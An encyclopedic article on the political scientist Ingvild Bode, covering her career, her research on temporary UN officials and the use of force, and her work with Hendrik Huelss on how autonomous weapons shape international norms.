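# Ingvild Bode: career and work on the United Nations, the use of force and autonomous weapons

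## Academic training and posts

Ingvild Bode is a political scientist who studies how international norms (states' shared standards of appropriate conduct) develop and change. She is Professor of International Politics at the University of Southern Denmark (SDU) in Odense and directs its Center for War Studies. Her early research covered individuals working for the United Nations and the rules on when states may go to war. Since about 2017 she has written mostly about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human involvement.

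Throughout this work, Bode has asked where the many norms and policies that shape the international agenda come from. In SDU's profile *Ingvild Bode*, an undated interview from her time as associate professor, she said that researchers know comparatively little about this. Her interest in weapons technology began with armed drones. She wanted to know how having them changed the way states use force, for instance in the targeted killing of terrorist suspects. She then moved on to artificial intelligence because she expected it to reshape societies well beyond war.

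### Norms and practices

International relations scholars use "norm" to mean a shared standard of what counts as appropriate behaviour, which differs a little from its everyday senses of what is usual or what is right. States put some norms into treaties. Others stay unwritten, and people may hardly notice that they follow them. Calling something a norm does not imply approval. In *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, a profile for the European Research Council, Ruigrok (2026) reports Bode's example of slavery, which was once a norm because people treated it as normal and appropriate, though we now find it utterly inappropriate.

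A practice is a patterned way of doing things in a social setting, such as a military's routine for testing a new weapon or training its operators. Laying landmines is a historical example. Armies used mines for decades before diplomats negotiated international conventions on them.

Bode argues that norms grow from the bottom up as well as through diplomacy. She accepts that they can arise in the way usually described, in which states set out their positions in a public forum such as the UN and negotiate a text that is then supposed to guide what they do. In her view, norms also form as a state develops, tests and fields a weapon, because the people involved settle into routines that begin to look normal. By the time diplomats take up the subject, militaries already have an idea of acceptable use that nobody debated in public. The interval can be long, since states may need years or decades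 to agree on specific rules for a new weapon.

The hard step in this argument is showing that a routine has become a norm. Soldiers may do something often without thinking it proper, so anyone who traces a norm to a practice has to show that people came to regard the practice as appropriate, not just that they repeated it.

### From Tübingen to Odense

Bode worked at the University of Tübingen in Germany from 2008 to 2012. Her biography on The Conversation, a news site for which academics write, lists her as a research fellow there, and according to *Ingvild Bode*, a biography from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, she also lectured. She took her doctorate at the same university. Her 288-page thesis, *The people of the United Nations* (2012), is about the capacity of individuals, as distinct from states or organisations, to change policy at the UN. Tübingen's catalogue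 dates the thesis to 2012, while both biographies date the degree to 2013, probably because German universities often confer the title some time after the candidate submits the thesis.

After finishing her doctoral thesis on the people of the UN, she spent 2013 to 2015 in Tokyo as an international research fellow of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a public body that funds research and brings foreign postdoctoral researchers to Japan. She held the fellowship jointly at the University of Tokyo and United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching institution.

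She moved to the University of Kent in Canterbury in 2015 as Lecturer in International Relations and became Senior Lecturer in 2018. Her two early books, one written with Aiden Warren, came out in 2014 and 2015. She began to publish on autonomous weapons with Hendrik Huelss while at Kent. According to the University of Kent's *Dr Ingvild Bode*, from 2017 to 2020 she also sat on the board of directors of the Academic Council on the United Nations System, an association of people who study the UN or work with it, and she was on its executive committee from 2018 to 2020.

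In 2020 she left Kent to become an associate professor at SDU, and that August she began AutoNorms, a European Research Council project on autonomous weapons and norms.

Bode became a full professor in the spring or early summer of 2024. She was still an associate professor in November 2023, when she won a large grant from the Independent Research Fund Denmark (Jørgensen 2023, *Sapere Aude grant for Ingvild Bode*). She had the same title in the byline of *Falling under the radar* (Bode 2024), an article published in March 2024 on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The university called her Professor in an advert for a postdoctoral post with a deadline of 24 June 2024, reposted by the job site GrabJobs. Several online biographies, including The Conversation's, still give the older title.

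The start of her directorship is harder to date. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a study of software that helps commanders choose targets, lists her as professor and director in its author's note. SDU (2025) described her as professor and head of the centre in February 2025.

Sten Rynning, a scholar of NATO, founded the Center for War Studies in 2011, before Bode's time in Denmark, and led it until 2019, according to SDU's *Sten Rynning to be the new director*. The center brings together researchers from politics, law, history and culture, and SDU groups their work into four streams: institutions, practices, technology and cultural representations of war. It also runs an annual conference and publishes reports by practitioners on the parts of international politics they know first-hand.

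In February 2025 Bode received the EliteForsk Prize, worth DKK 1.2 million (about €160,000). The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science awards it every year to five researchers under 45, according to University Post, the University of Copenhagen's newspaper. The Queen and the minister, Christina Egelund, presented the prizes in Copenhagen on 25 February, according to the Danish royal house (Kongehuset) in its notice *Uddeling af Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriets EliteForsk-priser 2025* (2025).

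SDU and the Independent Research Fund Denmark, which recommended Bode for the award, gave somewhat different public reasons for it. In its announcement, SDU credited her with showing that AI speeds up decisions in conflict and so raises the risk of civilian casualties. *SDU's researchers showered with awards in 2025* (Kongpetsak, 2025) quotes the fund's praise for her theories of how the design and use of AI affect norms, and of how norms develop "outside the public eye". The fund added that this work is also relevant to interactions between people and machines in health care and education. The fund's description is closer to her published work, which is mainly about norms and human control and much less about counting casualties.

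Bode also holds the Chair of Social Sciences at the Danish Institute for Advanced Study, SDU's interdisciplinary centre for elite research. SDU's staff page, *Ingvild Bode*, does not give a date for the appointment. Rynning, who founded the Center for War Studies, has also held a chair at the institute and later became the institute's director.

### The use of force and autonomous weapons

Most of the work that brought Bode these posts concerns the use of force, which in this field means military action by states. Two bodies of law apply. The UN Charter allows a state to use force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the authorisation of the Security Council. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, covers how a state may fight. For example, its forces must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not launch an attack if they expect it to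 harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. A state can comply with one body of law and break the other, so lawyers assessing a drone strike on a suspect abroad have to ask both whether the state had any right to strike in that country and whether it chose and attacked the target lawfully.

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many existing systems come close to this. Bode told Ruigrok that in some air defence systems, the machine identifies a target and recommends an attack, and a human supervisor answers yes or no. As long as the supervisor has to answer, a person still intervenes, although the machine has already done much of the analysis. Decision support systems are further from this definition, because they only analyse data and make recommendations to military staff, who may act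 on them with any weapon. One example is Project Maven, which the United States uses to process intelligence and find potential targets.

In the SDU interview, Bode separated two questions about autonomous weapons. The first is whether they can do what states expect of them, including whether anyone can use them lawfully. She found the answers highly speculative because they depend on guesses about what the technology can do now or in the future. The second question, which she considered more fundamental, is whether states should use such weapons at all. She argued that a decision to kill ought to weigh heavily on a human conscience, and that handing it to software threatens human dignity. This objection would remain even if better engineering settled the first question in the weapons' favour.

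Meaningful human control is the idea that people must keep real, not merely formal, control over decisions to use force. People disagree about what makes control real. Early in the debate, many participants wanted humans to directly supervise each specific decision to attack, and wanted a ban on anything that fell short of this. Air defence poses a problem for that standard because a supervisor formally approves every attack but, as Bode points out, may have as little as ten seconds to do so. She notes that this is hardly enough time to verify the target independently, and that the supervisor may end up rubber-stamping what the system proposes.

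Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang collected similar reports about decision support. A senior American targeting expert told Bloomberg that he could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour with Maven, against 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. These figures measure only pace, and 45 seconds might be enough if the software has already gathered the right evidence. Militaries expect analysts and software together to understand a battlefield better than either would alone. The ICRC has also said that such systems may help people comply with the law and reduce the risk to civilians. Bode and Bhila are more worried in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (2024). They stress automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine's output without question, which can lead people to accept decisions they would have doubted had a human made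 them alone. If they are right, users need to check a faster system more but have less time to do it.

Many states now define human control as covering a system's whole life, from design to use, and not only the moment of attack. Under this definition, designers hold part of the control because they determine whether a user can see why the software selected a target and can challenge the choice. Bode thinks developers must address these matters during design and testing, because only limited changes are possible once a system is in service. A weakness of the broader definition is that a government could cite careful design and testing as proof of control while nobody properly checks a particular attack.

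States argue about all this mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts meets under the convention to discuss autonomous weapons, and on 6 March 2024 Bode spoke about bias in military AI at an event alongside one of its sessions. The talks focus on weapons, so software like Maven, which only recommends targets, gets less attention. The CCW has 128 states parties and decides by consensus, so a few governments can hold up a decision. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that diplomats at the parties' conference in November 2026 could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban.

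## Early work on UN officials and the use of force

### Temporary officials and the three UNs

Bode's doctoral thesis was about temporary United Nations officials who serve for a few years, such as special envoys, advisers to the heads of agencies and human rights rapporteurs. In the book that grew out of it, *Individual Agency and Policy Change at the United Nations* (2015), she argued that these officials can start legal and institutional change. She disagreed with scholars who held that international bureaucrats can only defend the status quo.

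She summarised the argument for German readers in *Akteure des Stillstands oder des Wandels?* ("Agents of standstill or of change?", 2015), an article in the journal *Vereinte Nationen*. Admirers of the UN once idealised the neutral civil servant who put global goals first, and their model was Dag Hammarskjöld, Secretary-General in the 1950s. Observers have grown more sceptical since the 1970s. Bode concedes that national quotas for jobs and heavy administrative rules do little for staff commitment. But historians had spent ten years tracing the influence of UN ideas such as sustainable development, and she thought they had often left unclear how those ideas began.

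Bode uses a distinction between "three UNs" to explain how one official could matter in an organisation that governments run. The first UN is the member states and their diplomats. The second is the Secretariat, the organisation's own staff. The third is NGOs, academics, independent commissions and other outsiders who deal regularly with the UN. Diplomats have the power of a state behind them but must follow instructions. Staff have a mandate to promote the Charter's aims but need governments to fund and carry out their proposals. Outsiders can criticise freely but have limited access and no vote.

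Temporary officials hold what Bode calls an "insider-outsider" position, between the Secretariat and outsiders. They have access to decision-makers, and they can take more risks than permanent staff because their careers do not depend only on governments' goodwill. Bode names this position as one of three factors behind successful change.

Another factor is personality, since not everyone uses such freedom well. Bode includes a person's past experience in this, because someone who has worked for a government, for the Secretariat and in research knows how to talk to all of them. She also includes what psychologists call task focus, the degree to which a person puts getting the job done ahead of good relations. She expects successful officials to have a moderate amount, enough to risk confronting governments when the task requires it. The remaining factor is strategy, because an official has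 to present an idea in a way that appeals to states, staff and outsiders.

### Mahbub ul Haq and the Human Development Index

The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq advised the head of the UN Development Programme (UNDP) from 1990 to 1995. There he launched the annual *Human Development Report* and the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by health and education as well as income. Bode considers this success unthinkable without him.

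William Draper, UNDP's administrator, created the job for Haq and let him decide what to do with it. Haq wanted to put decades of UN figures on living conditions into readable form. He had little money but was independent, because UNDP's governing body did not have to approve the reports. UNDP and the General Assembly formally confirmed this arrangement in 1994 and 1995. Haq's independence allowed him to draw on well-known economists from outside the organisation, among them Amartya Sen, Frances Stewart and Paul Streeten.

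Haq's career had prepared him for the role. He had worked on economic planning in Pakistan, including at ministerial level, and had advised Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank. His studies at Cambridge and Yale helped him in elite circles. Bode concludes that he could speak effectively to rich and poor countries alike. Former colleagues recalled that he liked to put provocative claims into the reports and then argue with policymakers about them, and Haq said in 1994 that he had set out to embarrass decision-makers.

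Haq objected to measuring development by growth in gross national product (GNP). Growth figures do not show who gets the money, and higher growth had not automatically reduced poverty. He also argued that people's wellbeing depends on more than income, including things like clinics and schools. He proposed to define development as the widening of people's choices: to live a long and healthy life, get an education, afford a decent standard of living, and enjoy political freedom and human rights.

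The index covers only part of that definition, leaving out political freedom and human rights. Life expectancy represents health care, nutrition and hygiene. Literacy and average years of schooling represent education, and GNP per head represents living standards. The index converts each of these to a common scale and combines them into a single number. Haq accepted the omissions because he wanted a figure as crude as GNP that represented better things.

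A single number also made it possible to rank governments. Haq cited individual countries as good or bad examples, and compared pairs with similar populations but very different incomes to show that a poor country could do well on human development. The timing also helped, because critics had spent the 1980s attacking the structural adjustment programmes that international lenders required of poor countries, and the peaceful revolutions in Eastern Europe had just made it easier to talk about putting people first. The index did not replace GNP, but Bode argues that it became an important alternative.

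### Francis Deng and Marrack Goulding

Francis Deng, a Sudanese diplomat and anthropologist, was the Secretary-General's first representative on internally displaced people, who have fled their homes but remain in their own country. The 1951 Refugee Convention does not cover them, so they depend on their own government, which may have driven them out. Under the principle of "sovereignty as responsibility", Deng argued that a government that fails to meet its people's basic needs loses its claim to be left alone, and the responsibility for protecting them passes to the international level. He also led the drafting of the Guiding Principles on Internal Displacement, presented in 1998, which by 2015 had served as a basis for 29 national and six regional laws and policies.

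His mandate was vague and came with almost no UN money, so he obtained support from his employer, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In Bode's view, this made him an insider-outsider much like Haq, with official access and independent funding.

Bode gives Deng's term as 1991 to 2002, but elsewhere in the same article she dates the post to 1992 and says he held it for twelve years. The correct dates are almost certainly 1992 to 2004. The Commission on Human Rights requested the post in a resolution of 5 March 1992, and Deng's *Comprehensive study* (1993) for the commission gives his title as representative. He was still in office on 14 June 2004, when he co-signed the statement *Secretary-General's Representatives Welcome Appointment of African Rapporteurs on Rights Defenders* (2004). Walter Kälin succeeded him that September, according to *Walter Kälin*, an interview in Forced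 Migration Review.

The third case in *Individual Agency and Policy Change at the United Nations* is Marrack Goulding, a British diplomat who ran UN peacekeeping from 1986 to 1993. In those years missions expanded from monitoring ceasefires to tasks such as organising elections, and Bode examines Goulding's part in that change. Goulding fits the insider-outsider description less obviously than Haq or Deng, because he headed a department inside the Secretariat.

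### The missing failures

All three men succeeded, which limits what Bode can conclude from their cases. Haq's case is enough to refute the view that international bureaucrats can only defend the status quo, since his post and his reports did not exist before him. But Bode's larger claim is that position, personality and strategy explain why such people succeed. To support it, she would need to study advisers and envoys who had similar freedom and talent but whose ideas were not adopted. If there were many of them, luck and timing may have mattered more than she allows. Given the mood of 1990, another economist might have found an audience for a similar index.

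The theory predicts that successful officials will have a moderate to high degree of task focus. Haq did, but Deng had little. He avoided confrontation and visited only countries that invited him, 23 in all. Some NGOs were disappointed that he did not press uncooperative governments harder. Bode argues that Deng's colleague Roberta Cohen, a human rights expert, made up for this by voicing the criticisms he would not. This is plausible, but if a colleague can supply whatever trait an official lacks, it is hard to imagine a success that would count against the theory.

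The achievement was also partly Cohen's. In Forced Migration Review's *A personal tribute to Roberta Cohen*, Deng called the two of them "full partners". She and other NGO representatives had lobbied the UN to create his post before he held it, and she later helped to assemble the legal team that drafted the Guiding Principles. In *When Sovereignty Fragments, Who Protects the People?*, Deng and a co-author recall that he helped to develop the idea of sovereignty as responsibility while leading a team on Africa at Brookings. Deng may therefore have used his UN post more to spread the idea than to develop it. Bode stresses how well the idea suited the early 1990s, whereas Mares (2024), in *Recovering African contestation and innovation in global politics*, traces it to the problems of decolonisation.

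Bode concluded from the cases that those who fill temporary UN posts should look for people with qualities like Haq's and Deng's. That advice depends heavily on the missing comparison, because a recruiter needs to know how often people with those qualities fail.

### Self-defence after 11 September

Bode wrote her other early book, *Governing the Use-of-Force in International Relations* (2014), with Aiden Warren, a political scientist at RMIT University in Melbourne. They examined how far the Bush and Obama administrations thought they had to legitimise a greater use of force to stop terrorist networks and the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

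Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state must wait for the attack to begin. Those who think it need not wait usually cite an older customary rule from the *Caroline* incident of 1837, in which British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed a ship supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, later wrote that such an act was justified only if the need for self-defence was so instant and overwhelming that it left no time to deliberate. The Nuremberg tribunal applied the same test in 1946.

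Pre-emptive force is used against an attack that is about to happen, for instance when an enemy has massed its troops at the border, and it can pass Webster's test. Preventive force is aimed at a danger that may take months or years to develop, such as a hostile government that might one day acquire nuclear weapons. It fails the test because the threatened state still has time to negotiate or go to the Security Council.

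In its 2002 security strategy, the Bush administration spoke of pre-emption but claimed a right to act even when the time and place of an enemy attack were uncertain. Bode and Warren (2015), in *Altering the Playing Field*, argue that American policy thus conflated pre-emption with action against such uncertain threats, and that little changed under Obama despite his promises to reverse Bush's policies. They point especially to his programme of targeted killings by drone, and contrast it with his reluctance to use force in Libya and Syria. In their view, the United States kept lowering the threshold for using force and so helped to erode international law.

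The case for continuity between Bush and Obama is stronger on legal reasoning than on conduct. Obama's Justice Department stretched the word "imminent", advising that the government did not need clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. But Obama never invaded a country citing a future threat, as Bush did in Iraq. His lawyers also argued that the United States was already at war with al-Qaeda, in which case it would not have to justify each strike as a new act of self-defence.

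Erosion is harder to establish, because a powerful state can break or stretch a rule without changing it. The law shifts only if other states accept the change. Proving erosion would require tracing how other governments reacted and whether they began to make the same arguments for themselves.

Palgrave Macmillan published three academics' endorsements of *Governing the Use-of-Force in International Relations*. One of the three, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, praised the book for documenting continuity in American policy. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so these are weak evidence of how well the argument stands up to criticism.

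### Practices at the Security Council

In two articles for the *European Journal of International Relations*, Bode studied the everyday practices through which diplomats, officials and campaigners make policy. *Reflective practices at the Security Council* (2017), which appeared in a 2018 issue, is about children in armed conflict. The Security Council passed its first resolution on the subject in 1999 and created a working group in 2005. Theories limited to states can explain why some governments resisted, but Bode thought they could not explain where the content of the resolutions came from. The working group meets in private, so she interviewed 21 diplomats, UN officials and NGO representatives in 2013 and 2014.

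Bode argues that diplomats often have time to think, whereas scholars who follow the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu tend to treat skilled practice as instinctive, like a player's feel for a game. She takes a distinction between strategies and tactics from Michel de Certeau, a French theorist of everyday life. Council members use strategies to control the secure place they already have. NGOs rely on tactics, chiefly good timing, to make room for themselves because they have no such place, and UN officials use both strategies and tactics.

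Bode found that most of the ideas came from UN officials and NGOs, and that states then negotiated them into resolutions. Staff at UNICEF, the UN children's agency, supplied a list of six grave violations after elected Council members asked for help with drafting. NGO advocates, notably Jo Becker of Human Rights Watch, pressed for a system to monitor and report violations. The French ambassador, Jean-Marc de la Sablière, had met child soldiers on a Council visit to the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He spent a year negotiating Resolution 1612, which set up the monitoring system and the working group. The Council adopted it unanimously.

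The article also compares three of the Secretary-General's special representatives for children and armed conflict. Olara Otunnu, a former Ugandan ambassador, was at ease with diplomats, but some interviewees thought he could have made far better use of the early years. Radhika Coomaraswamy, a human rights lawyer, read her mandate broadly, and on field visits stayed until the other side signed a plan to end its violations. Several states then tried to narrow the mandate, and her successor, Leila Zerrougui, took more care to keep governments content.

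This comes closer to the comparison that the 2015 book lacks, although the office-holder was not the only thing that changed. In 2012 the Council's elected members included Pakistan, India and Colombia, and the UN's report on children named parties to conflict in all three countries. That year, some Council members abstained on a resolution on the subject for the first time. Bode does not claim to have found general causes, and she does not examine whether the resolutions protected children. The Council has at least continued to adopt them. Watchlist's *Mapping United Nations Security Council Recommendations and Other Provisions* (2025) lists 14 resolutions up to 2024, four of them from after the period she studied.

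### Peacekeepers and the protection of civilians

Bode wrote the other article with John Karlsrud of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs. Since 1999 the Security Council has told most new peacekeeping missions to protect civilians "under imminent threat of physical violence", by force if necessary. In 2014, however, the UN's internal oversight office found that missions routinely avoided using force to protect civilians. One common explanation is that the troops lack training and equipment. Bode and Karlsrud (2019), in *Implementation in Practice*, put more weight on the wording. States can agree on a norm because it is ambiguous, and each can then apply its own understanding without rejecting it.

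Bode and Karlsrud tested this on military advisers, the officers at delegations in New York who connect defence ministries with troops in the field. Only 73 of the UN's 193 member states had one. They received 30 responses to an online survey in 2015, held a half-day workshop and followed up with three interviews.

When Bode and Karlsrud asked what the key phrase about protecting civilians meant, only four of 16 respondents mentioned using force. Twelve of 19 said their country distinguished between offensive and defensive force, and seven said it did not. At the workshop, one adviser rejected offensive operations as part of the problem, and another answered that countries unwilling to fight should not send troops. Nine of 17 respondents said unclear rules of engagement, the orders that specify when soldiers may fire, were one reason it was hard to decide on using force. This surprised staff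 in the UN's peacekeeping department, who thought they had largely solved the problem. Bode and Karlsrud conclude that more precise guidance will not settle the norm's meaning, because states keep shaping that meaning as they put the norm into practice.

The survey is stronger evidence of disagreement than of this explanation for it. The samples are tiny, and African states were under-represented although they supplied about half of the UN's troops. Governments that want to keep their soldiers out of danger also have a reason to call clear rules unclear. Bode and Karlsrud acknowledge that ambiguity gives states room to avoid risk, but answers from New York are not enough to establish whether ambiguity causes inaction in the field or is only an excuse for it.

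Kjeksrud later studied 200 UN military protection operations in Africa between 1999 and 2017. In *Using Force to Protect Civilians*, he found that peacekeepers who used force to protect civilians succeeded as often as they failed. He argues that success requires a deep understanding of why and how the perpetrators attack. This fits Bode and Karlsrud's findings. When asked what made decisions about force difficult, 14 of 17 advisers cited a lack of intelligence, the most common answer.

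## The turn to autonomous weapons with Hendrik Huelss

### From drones to autonomous weapons

Bode came to autonomous weapons through her work on armed drones. Her 2014 book with Warren treated targeted killing as a matter of American legal policy. In 2017 she published a book chapter on the "unwilling or unable" formula, which the United States used as a test when deciding on drone targets. Under this formula, which is not in the UN Charter, a state may attack a terrorist group in another country without that country's consent if the local government will not or cannot deal with the group.

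Bode said in the SDU interview that one of her aims when she moved on to AI was to question the technology's "seemingly inevitable" progress.

Hendrik Huelss, her co-author in this work, was a postdoctoral researcher at Kent from 2016 to 2020. He has a doctorate in political science from the University of Copenhagen and had written about how norms change when people put them into practice. He then moved to Denmark as an assistant professor and a senior researcher on AutoNorms, according to the University of Southern Denmark's page *Hendrik Huelss*. His current profile at the university lists him as Associate Professor of International Relations at the Center for War Studies.

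Bode and Huelss have worked together since at least February 2017, when they took an unpublished paper to the International Studies Association's convention in Baltimore. In *Changing Warfare*, Bode and Huelss (2017) presented lethal autonomous weapons as a challenge to international norms. That October they wrote for a wider readership in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies.

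In the *Bulletin*, Bode and Huelss (2017) complained that people asked how law could regulate autonomous weapons but seldom how the weapons might change norms. They also thought the debate focused too much on sophisticated future machines. In robotics, an automated machine follows a fixed sequence of steps, whereas an autonomous one, such as a robotic vacuum cleaner, acts on what its sensors detect. Bode and Huelss argued that "stupid" weapons with this level of autonomy already cast doubt on human control and needed immediate attention.

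Their main example of how definitions matter was the British Ministry of Defence's August 2017 definition of "autonomous", which covered only systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". No weapon in service could do this. Britain had also declared that it had no armed autonomous aircraft and did not intend to develop any. Under the new definition, this declaration ruled out very little, because an aircraft that found and attacked targets by following programmed rules would count only as automated.

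In December 2017 the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, a British Quaker foundation, approved £20,000 over 36 months for Kent's School of Politics and International Relations to study lethal autonomous weapons and norms. Bode was the principal investigator, and the University of Southern Denmark lists the project as running from February 2018 to July 2021.

### Fundamental and procedural norms

Bode and Huelss (2018) published the full argument in the *Review of International Studies*, in the month the grant began, as *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*. They addressed it to constructivists, who hold that shared ideas and norms shape what states want and do, and made two criticisms of constructivist theories.

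Bode and Huelss argue that constructivists look for the origin of norms almost entirely in public debate. In the models of the late 1990s, campaigners persuade some governments to adopt a new norm, and others follow once enough have done so. Later constructivists objected that states go on disputing what a norm means after adopting it. Bode and Huelss reply that these disputes, too, are about a norm that somebody has already stated in public. Scholars of the chemical weapons ban, for example, concentrate on the debates after the weapons had been used and say much less about how armies first came to think of certain uses as acceptable.

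Bode and Huelss also criticised constructivists for studying too narrow a range of norms. Constructivists have mostly written about fundamental norms, which are standards of what is legally or morally right, such as human rights. Bode and Huelss added procedural norms, which are standards of what works well within an organisation. In an army these include efficiency, obedience to orders, survival and defeating the enemy. The two kinds can conflict. For example, shelling a building may be the quickest way to stop a sniper inside, but the law may forbid it if families live there.

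Antje Wiener, a constructivist, had already distinguished fundamental norms from the standardised procedures that carry them out. In her scheme, the procedures arouse less moral dispute. Bode and Huelss argue that procedures can also shape the norms. A general rule such as proportionality leaves a lot to the people who apply it, so their routines can determine what the rule means. The lack of dispute may even make procedures more powerful, since few outsiders examine them.

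One weapon in the article is the SGR-A1, a stationary sentry gun that South Korea developed in the 2000s and has used in the Demilitarized Zone on its border with North Korea. It has heat and motion sensors and an automatic firing system, so in theory it can detect, select and shoot a person without human intervention. It is unclear how easily its operators could switch it to this mode.

Suppose an army requires a soldier to approve every shot from such a gun. The gun has to send data to the soldier, who needs time to decide and reply, and an enemy may jam the connection. Judged by efficiency alone, the soldier is the weak point, so the army has a reason to reduce the soldier's role to a veto or remove it. If other units copy the arrangement and come to regard it as the proper way to run a sentry gun, it becomes a procedural norm. Rival armies may then adopt it for fear of falling behind.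 The norm changes what counts as acceptable force once governments and the public also think it right, perhaps because it keeps their own soldiers out of danger.

This sequence is only hypothetical for the sentry gun, but Bode and Huelss use drones as evidence that something like it can happen. The case for drone strikes rested on their precision and the safety of American troops, and in a 2013 poll 75 per cent of American voters approved of strikes on "people and other targets deemed a threat to the US". Bode and Huelss conclude that military efficiency had become a source of public legitimacy.

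The poll is weak evidence for this. Voters may have approved because they wanted terrorists dead and did not much care about the method. A drone also has a human operator who decides whether to fire, so people who accept drone strikes might still object to a machine making that decision. Bode and Huelss themselves doubt that the public would accept this.

They also concede that some procedural norms count against autonomy. Armed forces depend on control and are reluctant to give it up. The US military cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after investing heavily in them. Software is also poor at judging unusual situations. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a warning of an American nuclear attack as a false alarm. Bode and Huelss doubt that a system working within programmed limits would have detected that anything was wrong.

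They nevertheless expect the advantages to prevail, because once one state has such weapons, others will feel pressure to follow. They may be right, but the theory explains why an army's internal standards matter without predicting whether armies will put speed or control first. To find out, researchers have to examine particular weapons in use, as Bode did in her later studies of air defence and loitering munitions.

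### The 2022 book

McGill-Queen's University Press published the book that followed, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, in January 2022. In it, Bode and Huelss (2022) distinguish the international legal order, made up of rules, from the normative order, which consists of regular practices and the ideas of appropriate conduct that go with them, whether or not these are written down or formally agreed.

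International law takes account of practice through customary law, but a practice becomes customary law only if it is general and states follow it in the belief that the law requires or allows it. In Bode and Huelss's view, American drone strikes fell far short of meeting these conditions but still created a status quo that was hard to challenge. They use the term "silent norm-making" for the way weapons practices set standards without public debate.

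This distinction changes what Bode has to prove. Her earlier claim with Warren, that the United States was eroding international law, depends on whether other states accepted a change in the law. To show a change in the normative order, she needs evidence only that states or their armed forces have come to treat something as normal. Such evidence is easier to find but also easier to misread, because a government that says nothing about a drone strike may approve of it or may not want to quarrel with Washington.

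Bode and Huelss also describe the public debate in Geneva. The number of states that contributed formally to the talks rose from 35 in 2014 to 55 in 2018, then fell to 44 in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted the meetings. The number of contributors that supported a preventive ban rose from five to 17 between 2014 and 2020. Apart from Austria, these states were mainly from the Global South, and none was a major developer of the weapons, with the possible exception of China. Agreement still became harder to reach. In 2018 and 2019 delegates argued into the early hours over the wording of the final report, although the report had no legal force.

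The book's second chapter covers the history of submarines, chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and blinding lasers. States regulated or banned the first three only after using them in war, although a declaration signed at The Hague in 1899 had forbidden shells designed to spread poison gas. That declaration did not prevent gas warfare in the First World War, and comprehensive rules came later. In the *Bulletin*, Bode and Huelss had cited the unrestricted submarine warfare of the Second World War as a case in which fighting undermined norms that states had already accepted.

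The exception is blinding lasers, which states banned before they were fully operational, through a CCW protocol in force since 1998. Lasers had many civilian uses, so the ban counts against the argument that states cannot restrict a military technology without harming useful innovation. It is less encouraging as a precedent for defining what to ban, because the protocol covers weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, whereas autonomy is a feature that developers can add to many kinds of weapon on land, at sea and in the air.

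Reviewers generally welcomed the idea of procedural norms. Arsenault's (2022) review in *International Journal* stressed the book's point that some states deliberately promote vague rules, which helps to explain why formal talks so often fail to produce clear ones. The publisher's description quotes the same journal as saying that the authors "demonstrate" that standards for using these weapons have already emerged, which is strong praise because this is the claim that most needs proof.

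Commander Jason Highley of the US Navy was more critical. Reviewing the book for Air University Press, the US Air Force's academic publisher, he called its account of procedural norms novel and its overview of the Geneva talks excellent. But he found the prose heavy and thought the authors' advocacy distracted from their argument. He wrote that they imply procedural norms are less legitimate than norms negotiated by states, without having shown that the informal process is dangerous.

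Highley objected mostly to the chapter on air defence, in which Bode and Huelss use five accidents to argue that human control has become meaningless. He replied that human failure was a root cause of all five and that this, if anything, strengthens the case for more automation. He also doubted that the systems were fully autonomous, since people design and program them.

Neither objection is decisive. Bode and Huelss argue that such failures arise from the way people and machines work together, and that investigators often blame the operator for a problem the system helped to create. Highley's point about programming would mean that no machine could ever be autonomous, since every machine has a designer. His criticism that Bode and Huelss ignored the far more numerous occasions when air defence worked is stronger. Accidents can reveal how a system works, but finding out what armed forces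 regard as normal also requires studying routine operations. Bode's 2015 book on the UN had the opposite fault, since all three of its officials succeeded.

### Whether existing law is enough

Some lawyers think existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Valentin Jeutner, of the universities of Lund and Oxford, argues in a forthcoming chapter that they are comprehensively regulated by the law on when states may use force and the law on how they may fight. Legal Theory Blog published the chapter's abstract in September 2026 in *Jeutner on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons* (2026). In *Autonomous Weapons*, Trumbull (2020) explained how lawyers could interpret the basic principles of humanitarian law to regulate such weapons. Bode and Huelss report that Britain took a similar position in Geneva, and Bode told Ruigrok that the United States did too before it became more open to non-binding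 principles under President Biden.

Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, although no treaty deals specifically with them. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Any attack must then meet the rules on distinction and proportionality. GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, therefore goes too far in stating that no binding international law governs the weapons' use. GIGA itself accuses states of using them in breach of two articles of the 1977 agreement.

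The general rules are harder to apply. Lawyers disagree, for example, about whether software could ever judge proportionality. Assigning responsibility is also difficult. Bode and Huelss cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who points out that a war crime requires a person to act wilfully. If a weapon kills civilians through an error that nobody intended or foresaw, there may be no one to convict. Martin (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, thinks scholars have paid too little attention to whether humanitarian law itself needs to change.

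Jeutner leaves open whether states need stricter rules, but he challenges one common reason for wanting them, which Bode shares. He argues that death caused by an autonomous weapon is not necessarily more undignified than the same death caused by a weapon under human control. Bode and Huelss take dignity seriously, but they also report the ethicist Amanda Sharkey's warning that the word is too ambiguous to be the only basis for opposing these weapons.

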